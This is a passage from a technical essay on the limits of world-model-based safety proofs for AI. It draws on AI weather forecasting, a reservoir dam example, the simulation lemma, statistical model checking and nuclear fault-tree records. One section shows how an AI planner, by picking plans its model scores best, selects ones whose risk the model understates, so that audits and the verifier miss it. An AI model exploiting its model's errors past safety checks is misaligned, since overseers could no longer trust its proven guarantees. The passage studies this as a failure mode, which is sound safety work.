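Sun and colleagues trained several versions of the network FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. Another used no data on tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest categories. Others left out these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then used every version to forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

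All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed that storms were missing from the training data. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The results were more promising when the training data lacked strong storms in only one region, which suggests that a network can transfer what it learns from one ocean to another.

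*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three networks that each issue a single forecast. The comparison covers thousands of later events that broke the local heat, cold and wind records in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017.

The networks underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew as events exceeded the old record by wider margins. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". The remedies listed in the release include adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining networks with physical models.

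Other studies had found similar weaknesses. The 2026 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes learned models for the United States that beat physical models on average at forecasts more than two weeks ahead. The learned models made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physical models predicted reasonably well.

However, rarity alone does not predict where a network will fail. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, compared the network Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physical model on 104 storms in the north-west Pacific. Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller than the physical model's for the 83 storms with ordinary paths and 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly, but 33% smaller for the seven that looped,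 which were even rarer. The last two groups are so small that chance could account for much of either difference.

### What a single forecast represents

The main reply to Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concerns the way engineers train these networks. Many networks that issue a single forecast learn by minimising squared error, which makes them predict an average. Suppose a mass of hot air is equally likely to reach a city, bringing 42 °C, or to miss it, leaving 34 °C. The local record is 40 °C. For a forecast of x degrees, the expected squared error is

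$$\tfrac12(x-42)^2+\tfrac12(x-34)^2=(x-38)^2+16$$

The best forecast is 38 °C, although the temperature will never be 38 °C. A perfectly trained network would therefore miss every record in this situation, despite a 50% chance of one. A physical run follows one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast 42 °C half the time. The network is always 4 °C too low on days when the record is broken and 4 °C too high on the other days. A study that looks only at broken records leaves out the days when the network is too high, which is the forecaster's dilemma again.

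*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the scoring method matters. The paper, whose co-author Zhang also led the earlier study, compares HRES with three networks on forecasts from 2022, one to ten days ahead. The table gives the share of actual records each model missed and the share of its forecast heat records that did not happen.

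| Model | Heat records missed | Forecast heat records that did not happen | Wind records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms for heat. It forecast about 1.5 heat records for each one that occurred, while Aurora forecast about 0.4. When Biegert, Zhang and colleagues scored only the days on which records fell, HRES generally scored best, as in the earlier study. When they used a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three networks at longer ranges. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

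They also separated how informative each model's forecasts were from how well the size of the forecasts matched the outcomes. All four models were similarly informative about extremes, and most of the difference in their scores came from how well the sizes matched.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used the same statistical method to convert each single-valued forecast into a probability distribution. GraphCast and FuXi were then the most informative in most settings, even at record thresholds. But the conversion used the same data as the scoring, so the result shows the networks' potential, not how well a forecaster could have done with them at the time.

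The argument about averages explains why networks miss records, but not why HRES has smaller errors on record days. In the city example, the network's mean squared error on those days is 16, while the physical run's is 32 because it is exactly right half the time and 8 °C too low the other half. A network that predicted the correct average should therefore beat a single physical run even on record days. For heat, a possible explanation for HRES's smaller errors is that it forecasts too many records. For wind, HRES forecast about the right number, so it is more likely that the networks' averages were too low or that HRES had better information.

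### Ensembles on record heat

A fairer test is to compare whole probability forecasts. Newer learned models produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them directly with ECMWF's ensemble.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, did this for temperatures over land in 2022. They used two learned ensembles, WeatherGen with 56 members and WeatherNext 2 with 64. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services usually correct raw output before issuing a forecast.

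The second column of the table gives the reduction in Brier score, relative to ECMWF's raw ensemble, for forecasts of heat records three days ahead. The last column covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records forecast per record observed | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 0.68 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 1.39 | 9–16% |
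| WeatherGen | 21% | 1.05 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 1.03 | 9–17% |

Even with a perfect 50-member ensemble, the observed temperature would be above every member on about 2% of all days, and more often on record days, because a study selects those days for their heat. This happened far more often with ECMWF's raw ensemble than with the others. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its local record, the temperature was above every member of the raw ensemble in forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours earlier. WeatherGen gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

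The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the networks did. Many of the raw ensemble's misses occurred because its members were too close together and often too cool. Forecasters could fix this without changing the physics, using a simple formula fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. But the correction went too far, and the corrected ensemble forecast 39% more records than occurred.

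Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's, also for 2022. They measured how far each new record exceeded the old one in local standard deviations, based on how much the hottest value in a given month varies from year to year. Their main score was the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record.

For record-breaking heat, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's two days ahead and 2% to 10% better ten days ahead. Their advantage grew with the margin by which the heat exceeded the old record. When that margin was two standard deviations, they scored 55% to 62% better two days ahead.

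Despite the networks' growing advantage, WeatherNext 2 did worse than ECMWF's ensemble when the largest heat records occurred. Its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse on cases that exceeded a record by two standard deviations, though there were only 28 of these and some may belong to the same heatwave. WeatherNext 2 scored better overall because the physical ensemble forecast these extreme records about eight times too often, which worsened the ensemble's score on the many days when none occurred. Part of that excess may come from a mismatch between the physical model and ERA5, the source of the thresholds.

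Avoiding false alarms still takes skill, and a safety proof requires the probability of an unlikely event.

The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's on wind records, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, only one of the four still did better than ECMWF's on winds two standard deviations beyond the record.

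### Tropical cyclones

Cyclones combine the two problems because forecasters must predict both a storm's path and its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. The best was FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, which gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared.

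FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Training for both networks began with ERA5, which understates the strongest cyclone winds, and continued with more detailed ECMWF data. The extra training reduced the error but did not remove it. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that ERA5 still influences the networks.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), by the developers of the WeatherNext Cyclones model, reports that adding a database of historical cyclones to the usual weather data used for training can help. On storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. If independent tests confirm this, much of the weakness on peak winds came from the training data rather than from machine learning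 itself.

### How the reference data change the ranking

Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers judge forecasts against an estimate of what the weather was. Most use either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational estimate, which is the starting state of each HRES run. The two estimates agree well enough on ordinary days but not on record-breaking events.

Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational estimate, treating each grid cell and time as a separate case. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both, although many of the others were close to one another in place and time.

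The choice of reference data can reverse a ranking of forecast models. When Wessel and colleagues used the operational estimate as the truth, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, which had been adjusted to that estimate, clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble. Against ERA5, the two networks performed much closer to ECMWF's ensemble and had worse Brier scores than it for records three days ahead. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did worst of all the models against the operational estimate but clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble against ERA5.

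Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the earlier comparison of single forecasts using 2020 data. With ERA5 as the reference, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records. With the operational estimate as the reference, HRES had the smallest errors on those records. HRES had smaller errors on wind records with either reference, so the evidence against single learned forecasts is stronger for wind than for temperature.

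Weather stations provide a more independent check, though both estimates also use station readings. Against 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% three days ahead, less than half of its gain when scored against the operational estimate. Half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, and just over 60% were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble.

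### New to one place or new to every place

Studies from 2026 provide strong evidence that learned models can forecast values beyond local records. Learned ensembles gave better probabilities for heat in 2022 than the leading physical ensemble did. The question is still open for wind and cyclone strength, and most of the ensemble evidence comes from a single year.

But a local record may still fall within the range of the network's training data. A temperature that London has never reached is ordinary on a summer day in Baghdad, and the same network is trained on data from both places. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this and add that weather can be unfamiliar to the network without breaking any record.

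According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a learned model forecast the 2024 rain in Dubai up to eight days ahead, even though the rainfall was about twice the highest value for that region in the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes such forecasts to models learning from heavy rain in other regions.

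The experiment by Sun and colleagues is closer to a test of global novelty, because one version of their network was trained without strong cyclones from any ocean. It also avoids the objection about averages, since the versions differed only in their training data. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments of this kind and say that their own results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

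In one such experiment with the opposite result, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) trained a generator of artificial rainstorms without 96 of the most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. The generator still produced storms that were longer and more intense than the cut-off. However, the researchers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and told it to produce an extreme storm. Generating a plausible storm this way is easier than predicting that one is coming, and it does not show how often such storms occur.

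As with the network trained on orbits, good forecasts are weak evidence that a weather model has learned the physics. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned weather models lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors that occurs in physical models. When they ran Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, errors grew more realistically, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

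For a safety proof, the most important difference is how often researchers can check the forecasts. Many local weather records are broken each year, and each forecast starts from a recent observation of the atmosphere, which may already show a heatwave forming. The reservoir's flood comes without warning in the inflow data, and the specification is about its probability over a whole year.

Suppose the engineers train a network on ten years of inflows from 1,000 rivers, ten of which have a lake like theirs upstream. The data would contain about 3.7 outburst floods on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. If the inputs include a map of each valley, the network might learn to associate floods with lakes behind loose debris, much as FourCastNet applied what it learned about storms in one ocean to another. If it has only the inflows, it cannot identify the dangerous valleys before they flood.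 At best it would assign every river the average risk of about 0.04% a year, a hundredth of the true risk at the reservoir.

Checking the network on new data would take a long time, because there is only a 31% chance in any one year that at least one of the ten lakes bursts. If no river in the training data had ever had an outburst flood, the network would resemble the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones. That version's error could be found by testing it on Category 5 storms, but the engineers would have no outburst floods to test on.

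## What an unseen error does to a safety proof

The reservoir engineers have no outburst floods to test their model on, so they will use it in the safety proof without noticing its error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how much that error can weaken the guarantee.

### Errors that add up over time

The rule applies to a specification that covers a fixed number of steps, n. Suppose the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The probability that the AI meets the specification in the real world is then at least

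$$(1-e)^n$$

The real world matches the model through all n steps with at least this probability, and the proof holds for as long as they match. The steps need not be independent, provided the chance of a new error at each step never exceeds e, whatever happened earlier.

At the reservoir, a step is one day, and the natural dam makes e equal to 1 in 10,000. A proof that the reservoir's dam never overflows in the model supports 96.4% confidence that it will not overflow within a year, 69% within ten years, and 16% within fifty. These figures are exact in this case because every outburst flood overtops the reservoir's dam. In general the rule is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a violation, including harmless ones.

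A proof may allow some risk p per step, and then the total risk per step is at most p + e. Suppose the engineers enlarge the gates until the verifier can prove a daily risk of at most 1 in 1,000,000. The proof alone implies a yearly risk of at most about 0.04%, but the model's error raises that bound to 3.62%. Making the proven risk a thousand times smaller would lower the bound only to 3.58%. Even if the proven risk were zero, e would have to be below about 1 in 365,000 to support the 0.1% limit.

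The inflow record cannot supply such a figure. By the rule of three, ten flood-free years show only that e is below about 0.0008 a day, and with that value the formula gives 74% confidence for the next year. The engineers could instead estimate e from a survey of the valley, or from how often similar models have omitted a major hazard. The second kind of evidence concerns the model as a whole. If the engineers think there is a 1% chance that a lake exists, that chance does not grow each day, so they should not put 1% into the formula as a daily error.

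### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this second kind of doubt. A scientific report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let f be the chance that the argument is flawed, r₀ the risk of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and r₁ the risk if it is flawed. Then

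$$\text{overall risk} = (1-f)\,r_0 + f\,r_1$$

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

At the reservoir, the argument might count as sound if the model includes every important source of floods. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.04% if the model is complete, as calculated in the proof, and 3.6% if a hazard is missing. To meet the 0.1% limit, the engineers must be more than 98% sure that nothing is missing. If the missing hazard could overtop the dam every other year on average, they would have to be about 99.9% sure.

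Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: an adequate background theory, an adequate model derived from it, and correct calculations. Calculations go wrong more often than people expect. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest dose errors in 1–2% of cases, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors.

A machine-checked proof mainly improves the third part, the calculations. Suppose the engineers put the chance that the hydraulic theory is adequate at 99.9%, the model at 98% and the calculations at 99%. The chance of some flaw is then 3.1%. Perfect calculations would reduce it to 2.1%, nearly all of it from the model.

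Estimates of how often whole arguments fail are rough. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all received the scrutiny given to the top ones. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws and note that error rates may differ between sciences.

A published safety bound can be wrong by a factor of ten. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how physicists analysed whether a particle collider at Brookhaven could destroy the Earth. Under one set of assumptions, they put the risk below 1 in 5,000 and called this a comfortable margin. After a critic, Kent, pointed out problems in the analysis, they revised the figure down to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew their judgement about what risk was acceptable.

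Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could as easily make the true risk lower as higher, but when an argument claims a tiny probability, almost any other value is higher. They also reject the idea that this doubt makes such arguments useless, because a second, independent argument reduces it. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. A second proof from the same world model would not be independent, and neither would a second team's model if it relied on the same flood-free record.

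### Accuracy where the system will go

Predictive checks and cross-validation average a model's errors over the recorded data, so an error in a rarely visited condition has little effect on the result. A safety proof needs the model to be accurate in the conditions that the AI will bring about, which may differ from those in the data.

Suppose the world model predicts outflow through the gates correctly until the reservoir is 90% full, and overstates it by 20% above that level. The human operators let the water rise that high on one day in 200, so the average error in their records is 0.1%. An AI that stores more water for the summer might let it rise that high on one day in four. The average error would then be 5%, and the errors would occur on the days when the dam was closest to overflowing.

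Let ρ(s) be the share of recorded days spent in condition s, and d(s) the share under the AI. Then

$$\text{average error under the AI} \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d(s)}{\rho(s)} \times \text{average error in the record}$$

If the AI enters a condition that never occurs in the record, the ratio is infinite and the record gives no bound. Zou (2026) makes a related point about cause and effect in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer has to know how worsening visibility affects a car's safety.

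### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, have a general result about how model errors affect a plan. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and each step brings a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value V is the expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each step of delay. The total behaves roughly as if it covered 1/(1 − γ) steps, a number called the effective horizon.

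Let e be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the real world give to any event at the next step. If the two have the same rewards, the simulation lemma, as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) sets it out, becomes

$$\big|V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{real}}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, e\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

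where R_max is the largest reward in one step. To see why, replace the real world by the model one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any later outcome by at most e, so it changes the value by at most e times the most that the later rewards could be worth. Adding up these changes over the effective horizon gives the bound.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. A longer horizon gives more opportunities for an error and leaves more to lose from each one. For the natural dam, e is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The table is for a reservoir that earns a reward of 1 on every day it works and is permanently destroyed by an outburst flood. Both losses are shares of the largest possible value.

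| Effective horizon | Bound from the lemma | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 36% | 27% |
| 100 years | 365% | 78% |

The lemma's bound always holds, but at the longest horizon it is useless because it exceeds 100%, the most anyone can lose. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a sharper version and shows that the original is the best linear approximation to it when errors are small. The sharper version cannot help much with the reservoir's ten-year loss, because the 27% loss is real. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains must come from how the model is trained, and proposes training it for the worst case.

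Held-out data cannot measure e, because e is the worst error over every state and action. Other versions of the lemma use averages. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that the policy reaches inside the model. Engineers can find these by running the model, but they can measure the error there only if the real reservoir has been in the same conditions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version that takes the error on the recorded data and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data.

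### How an optimiser finds a model's errors

An AI that plans with a model does not encounter the model's errors at random. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The AI need not intend this, because choosing the option with the best predicted outcome is enough to cause it.

Suppose the AI compares many plans for operating the gates, and every one has a true yearly risk of 0.2%, twice the limit. The model's estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.6, too high as often as too low, and the errors are independent between plans. The AI picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

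| Plans compared | Typical estimate for the chosen plan | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.20% |

When the optimiser searches ten plans, the one it chooses appears to meet the specification more than half the time, and with a hundred plans it nearly always does. An audit of randomly chosen plans would not reveal the overconfidence, because the model's estimates for those plans are unbiased on a logarithmic scale. The verifier would not catch it either, because it calculates with the same model. A more powerful optimiser makes the overconfidence worse because it searches more plans.

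Real model errors are not independent, and some matter more than others. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle. The model then predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop. An AI that uses a model only for training can acquire the same kind of fault, because its policy may keep biases from the imagined experience after training ends.

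Engineers could penalise plans on which several models disagree. But an optimiser may take the system far from the training data, and Vakalis found with DreamerV3 that disagreement is a poorer guide to errors there.

### Specifications without a time limit

The rule for (1 − e)^n covers a fixed period, but people may want a guarantee that a system will never do something. Statistical model checking can test such a claim by running the system many times and counting how often it violates the specification. It works directly for bounded properties, which *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) defines as those that a finite run can decide. These include whether the dam overflows within a year, but not whether it ever overflows.

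To get beyond finite runs, the methods use the structure of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A chain with finitely many states eventually enters a closed set, meaning a set of states it can never leave. If no state in that set violates the specification, the chain will be safe from then on. Establishing from samples that the set is closed is difficult, because the set might have an exit that the chain has not yet taken.

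The usual solution is to assume that every possible transition has at least some known probability, p_min. An exit would then go unseen in k visits to a state with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k. To keep this below δ, as in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019), the tester needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

Suppose the engineers treat all ordinary days as a single safe state, ignore the small risk from rain, and set δ at 5%. If they assume that no possible transition is rarer than 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 visits. Their flood-free record has 3,650 days, so they would conclude that ordinary days form a closed set and the dam will never overflow. But the natural dam will eventually give way with probability one. If they had assumed 1 in 10,000, they would have needed about 30,000 days, or 82 years, and the method would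 have reached no conclusion from their record.

Without p_min, testers need some other knowledge of the chain. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) lists alternatives such as the chain's layout or its second-largest eigenvalue, which governs how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. An engineer can read p_min from the code of a program that makes random choices with stated probabilities, but a valley has no code to read, and a finite record can't rule out rarer transitions.

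### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of making a world model from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. They suggest a test only for Level 2, so the other entries in the third column follow from the definitions.

| Level | World model | What people could test it against | Would the test reveal the lake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | The AI's behaviour in trials | Only if it bursts during a trial |
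| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Held-out data | Only if the data contain a burst |
| 2 | A machine-learned model that generates causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature | Perhaps, if the literature covers natural dams in such valleys |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have audited in full | The experts' knowledge | If an expert asks what lies upstream |
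| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | The laws, and measurements of present conditions | Only if somebody surveys the valley |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing beyond the proof | Irrelevant, but no dam could meet an overflow limit in every possible world |

Moving up the levels changes the kind of evidence more than the amount. Level 1 has all the limits of predictive checks and cross-validation, while Level 3 depends on people who know what to look for. Even Level 4 needs facts that physical laws don't contain. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on the state of human cells. Whether there is a lake above a reservoir is another such fact.

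A single system can mix levels. Engineers might verify the gate sensors at Level 5 but use a weaker model of the people downstream. The system's guarantee would then depend heavily on the weaker model wherever the specification concerns people.

### Dickson's objection and the reply

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, quotes his main points. He argued that proofs about the physical world would concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations", would need detailed data about the starting conditions, and might hold only for short periods. One of his examples is the Mars lander Perseverance, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software was free of certain design errors,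 but no guarantee about the landing itself, or even against a faulty transistor in the computer.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a broader version of the objection, that the world may be too complex to model. They write that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which the verifier can take into account. They add that any AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. Their most general reply is that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the real world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

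*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature, so a cautious model does not need complete data about the starting conditions. The essay also argues that safety claims need not be either certainties or mere estimates, because a verifier can prove that a risk is at most 1%.

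A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful cautious models are feasible, and argued that monitoring a system would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The argument about monitoring goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a model is a good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Another commenter agreed with much of the criticism but thought AI could meaningfully help with software security.

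The reply about assumptions is correct but limited. Ten years of testing the AI on the real reservoir would have the same 31% chance of including an outburst flood as the inflow record, so dropping the world model would not solve the problem. The proof would also still cover combinations of ordinary inflow and gate settings that testers might never try. However, a world model makes explicit only the assumptions its makers put in it. An auditor could challenge the engineers' stated assumption that each day's inflow is an independent draw from one distribution, but the model does not include a lake.

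The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. An AI that follows a plan needs a model that is accurate along its intended path, and it can correct mistakes as it goes. A safety proof has to cover everything relevant that might happen, including events that nobody planned. The ability to follow a plan is therefore little evidence of the ability to prove safety.

Short guarantees have the same problem. If the verifier renews a one-day proof every morning, each proof supports 99.99% confidence, but the risk over a year is still 3.6% unless the morning checks bring new information about the lake. Dickson's objection is therefore most serious for specifications that demand very small risks over long periods. If the limit were 5% a year, an error of 1 in 10,000 a day would be tolerable, and the engineers would need far less evidence to show that e was small enough.

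## Estimating rare failures from more common events

Engineers seldom have a record of the disaster they want to rule out, but they often have records of smaller events that could lead to it, such as a jammed gate or a power cut. If they know how the smaller events combine, they can use these records to estimate how often the disaster would happen. They can also produce the missing events on a test track or in a simulation.

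### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and work back to the smaller failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities when any one failure is enough.

Suppose the reservoir has two gates, either of which can handle an ordinary flood, and each gate sticks once in 1,000 attempts to open it. If they fail independently, both stick once in 1,000,000 attempts. Now suppose that 1% of each gate's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power cut. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With q as the probability that one gate fails and β as the share of its failures that strike both,

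$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2 \approx 0.00001 + 0.000001$$

The estimate is now about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. A third gate would hardly lower it if the same power cut disabled that gate too.

The engineers could try to measure β by checking, each time one gate sticks, whether the other has stuck as well. Showing with 95% confidence that β is at most 1% would take about 300 failures of one gate with no joint failure among them, which would require about 300,000 attempts. Showing directly that the joint failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 would also take about 300,000 attempts. The fault tree therefore doesn't reduce the testing needed for its largest term unless the engineers estimate β from other equipment.

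Shared causes of failure can be hard to foresee. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists a case from the Kewaunee reactor in 1975, when resin beads leaked from the water-treatment system and clogged the strainers of the emergency feedwater pumps. Some of the pumps had electric motors and another had a steam turbine, but all drew water through strainers.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives a more extreme case. If each of the 13 backup diesel generators at Fukushima had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of them at once.

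Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between components that are each working as specified, and a table of component failure rates does not include these failures.

Engineers can use a fault tree to estimate the probability of a rare combination of failures without having observed it, but they must assume that they have listed every important combination and know how the parts depend on one another. At the reservoir, the fitted model predicts about one day a year with an inflow above 8 million cubic metres. If the AI needs a gate on each such day, the two gates add only about 0.001% a year to the risk of overflow. The tree omits the lake, which adds 3.6%.

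### Calculated and observed core damage

Nuclear power is the best-known test of this method, because regulators have used fault trees since the 1970s and several reactors have since melted down. The US regulator's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, after a critical review, the regulator said it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable. Regulators still use such calculations, and the US goal is now a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year.

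In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) counted core melts in commercial power reactors worldwide through 2011. Raju made a similar count through 2012 and compared it with the makers' calculations for three newer designs.

| Basis of the estimate | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Makers' calculations for three newer designs | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million |
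| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years (Rose and Sweeting's count) | 1 in 3,700 |
| Eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years (Raju's count) | 1 in 1,900 |

The 95% interval around 1 in 3,700 runs from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 13,500, which excludes the 1975 estimate. If that estimate had been right for all the world's reactors, the chance of four or more melts would have been about 0.7%. The makers' figures are much further from the observed rate. Raju starts with no preference between accident rates, counts Fukushima as a single accident, and puts the probability that the true rate is as low as 1 in 10 million at about 4 in a trillion trillion.

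The two counts differ partly because Rose and Sweeting count the three Fukushima meltdowns as one, since a single tsunami caused them all, while Raju counts them separately because each reactor also contributes its own years of operation. Rose and Sweeting also include a 1967 accident at Dumfries in Scotland that Raju leaves out, and Raju includes partial melts in France and East Germany that they leave out.

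It matters more which reactors the calculation describes. The makers' figures are for new designs, and the accidents happened in older ones, so the figures could be right even though older reactors melted far more often. Raju replies that the record remains virtually impossible to reconcile with such low figures even if safety has improved exponentially. In one of Rose and Sweeting's two datasets, the rate of known incidents and accidents of all sizes fell from about 1 per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 per 250 in 2010. That is a 2.5-fold improvement, while the record and the makers' figures differ by a factor of several hundred at least. But learning to run old reactors better is different from building safer ones, and the new designs have too little operating experience to settle the question.

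The 1975 study was about American plants, so the case against it is also weaker than the table suggests. American plants had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in 3,731 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that many reactor-years would have been 17%, so the accident is not very surprising. Later American and German studies gave average estimates from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2,900, depending on the plant. Rose and Sweeting's worldwide figure of 1 in 3,700 lies within that range, but Raju's 1 in 1,900 is higher than all of them.

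In his talk *Beware of the Assumptions*, Apostolakis (2014), then a commissioner of the US nuclear regulator, calls estimates from accidents at whole plants "global statistical analysis", as opposed to estimates built up from components. The global method includes the effects of causes that nobody listed, but it treats a Soviet reactor of the 1980s and a new French one as draws from the same population. Estimates built up from components can distinguish between the two reactors, but they omit whatever the analysts failed to think of. The accident record is good evidence that analysts have left things out, though it can't show how much is missing from the calculation for a particular new reactor.

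### Precursors and near misses

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) estimated the core-melt frequency from the operating record, including near misses, and then used Bayes' theorem to update that estimate with the Reactor Safety Study's figure. They treated the study as an expert's opinion, and their model of its credibility allowed for the views of the study's critics.

After Three Mile Island, the US regulator began to analyse near misses systematically. Its programme looks for precursors, meaning events that bring a plant closer to core damage, in four steps:

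1. A contractor screens the event reports that plants must file and discards about 85% of them.
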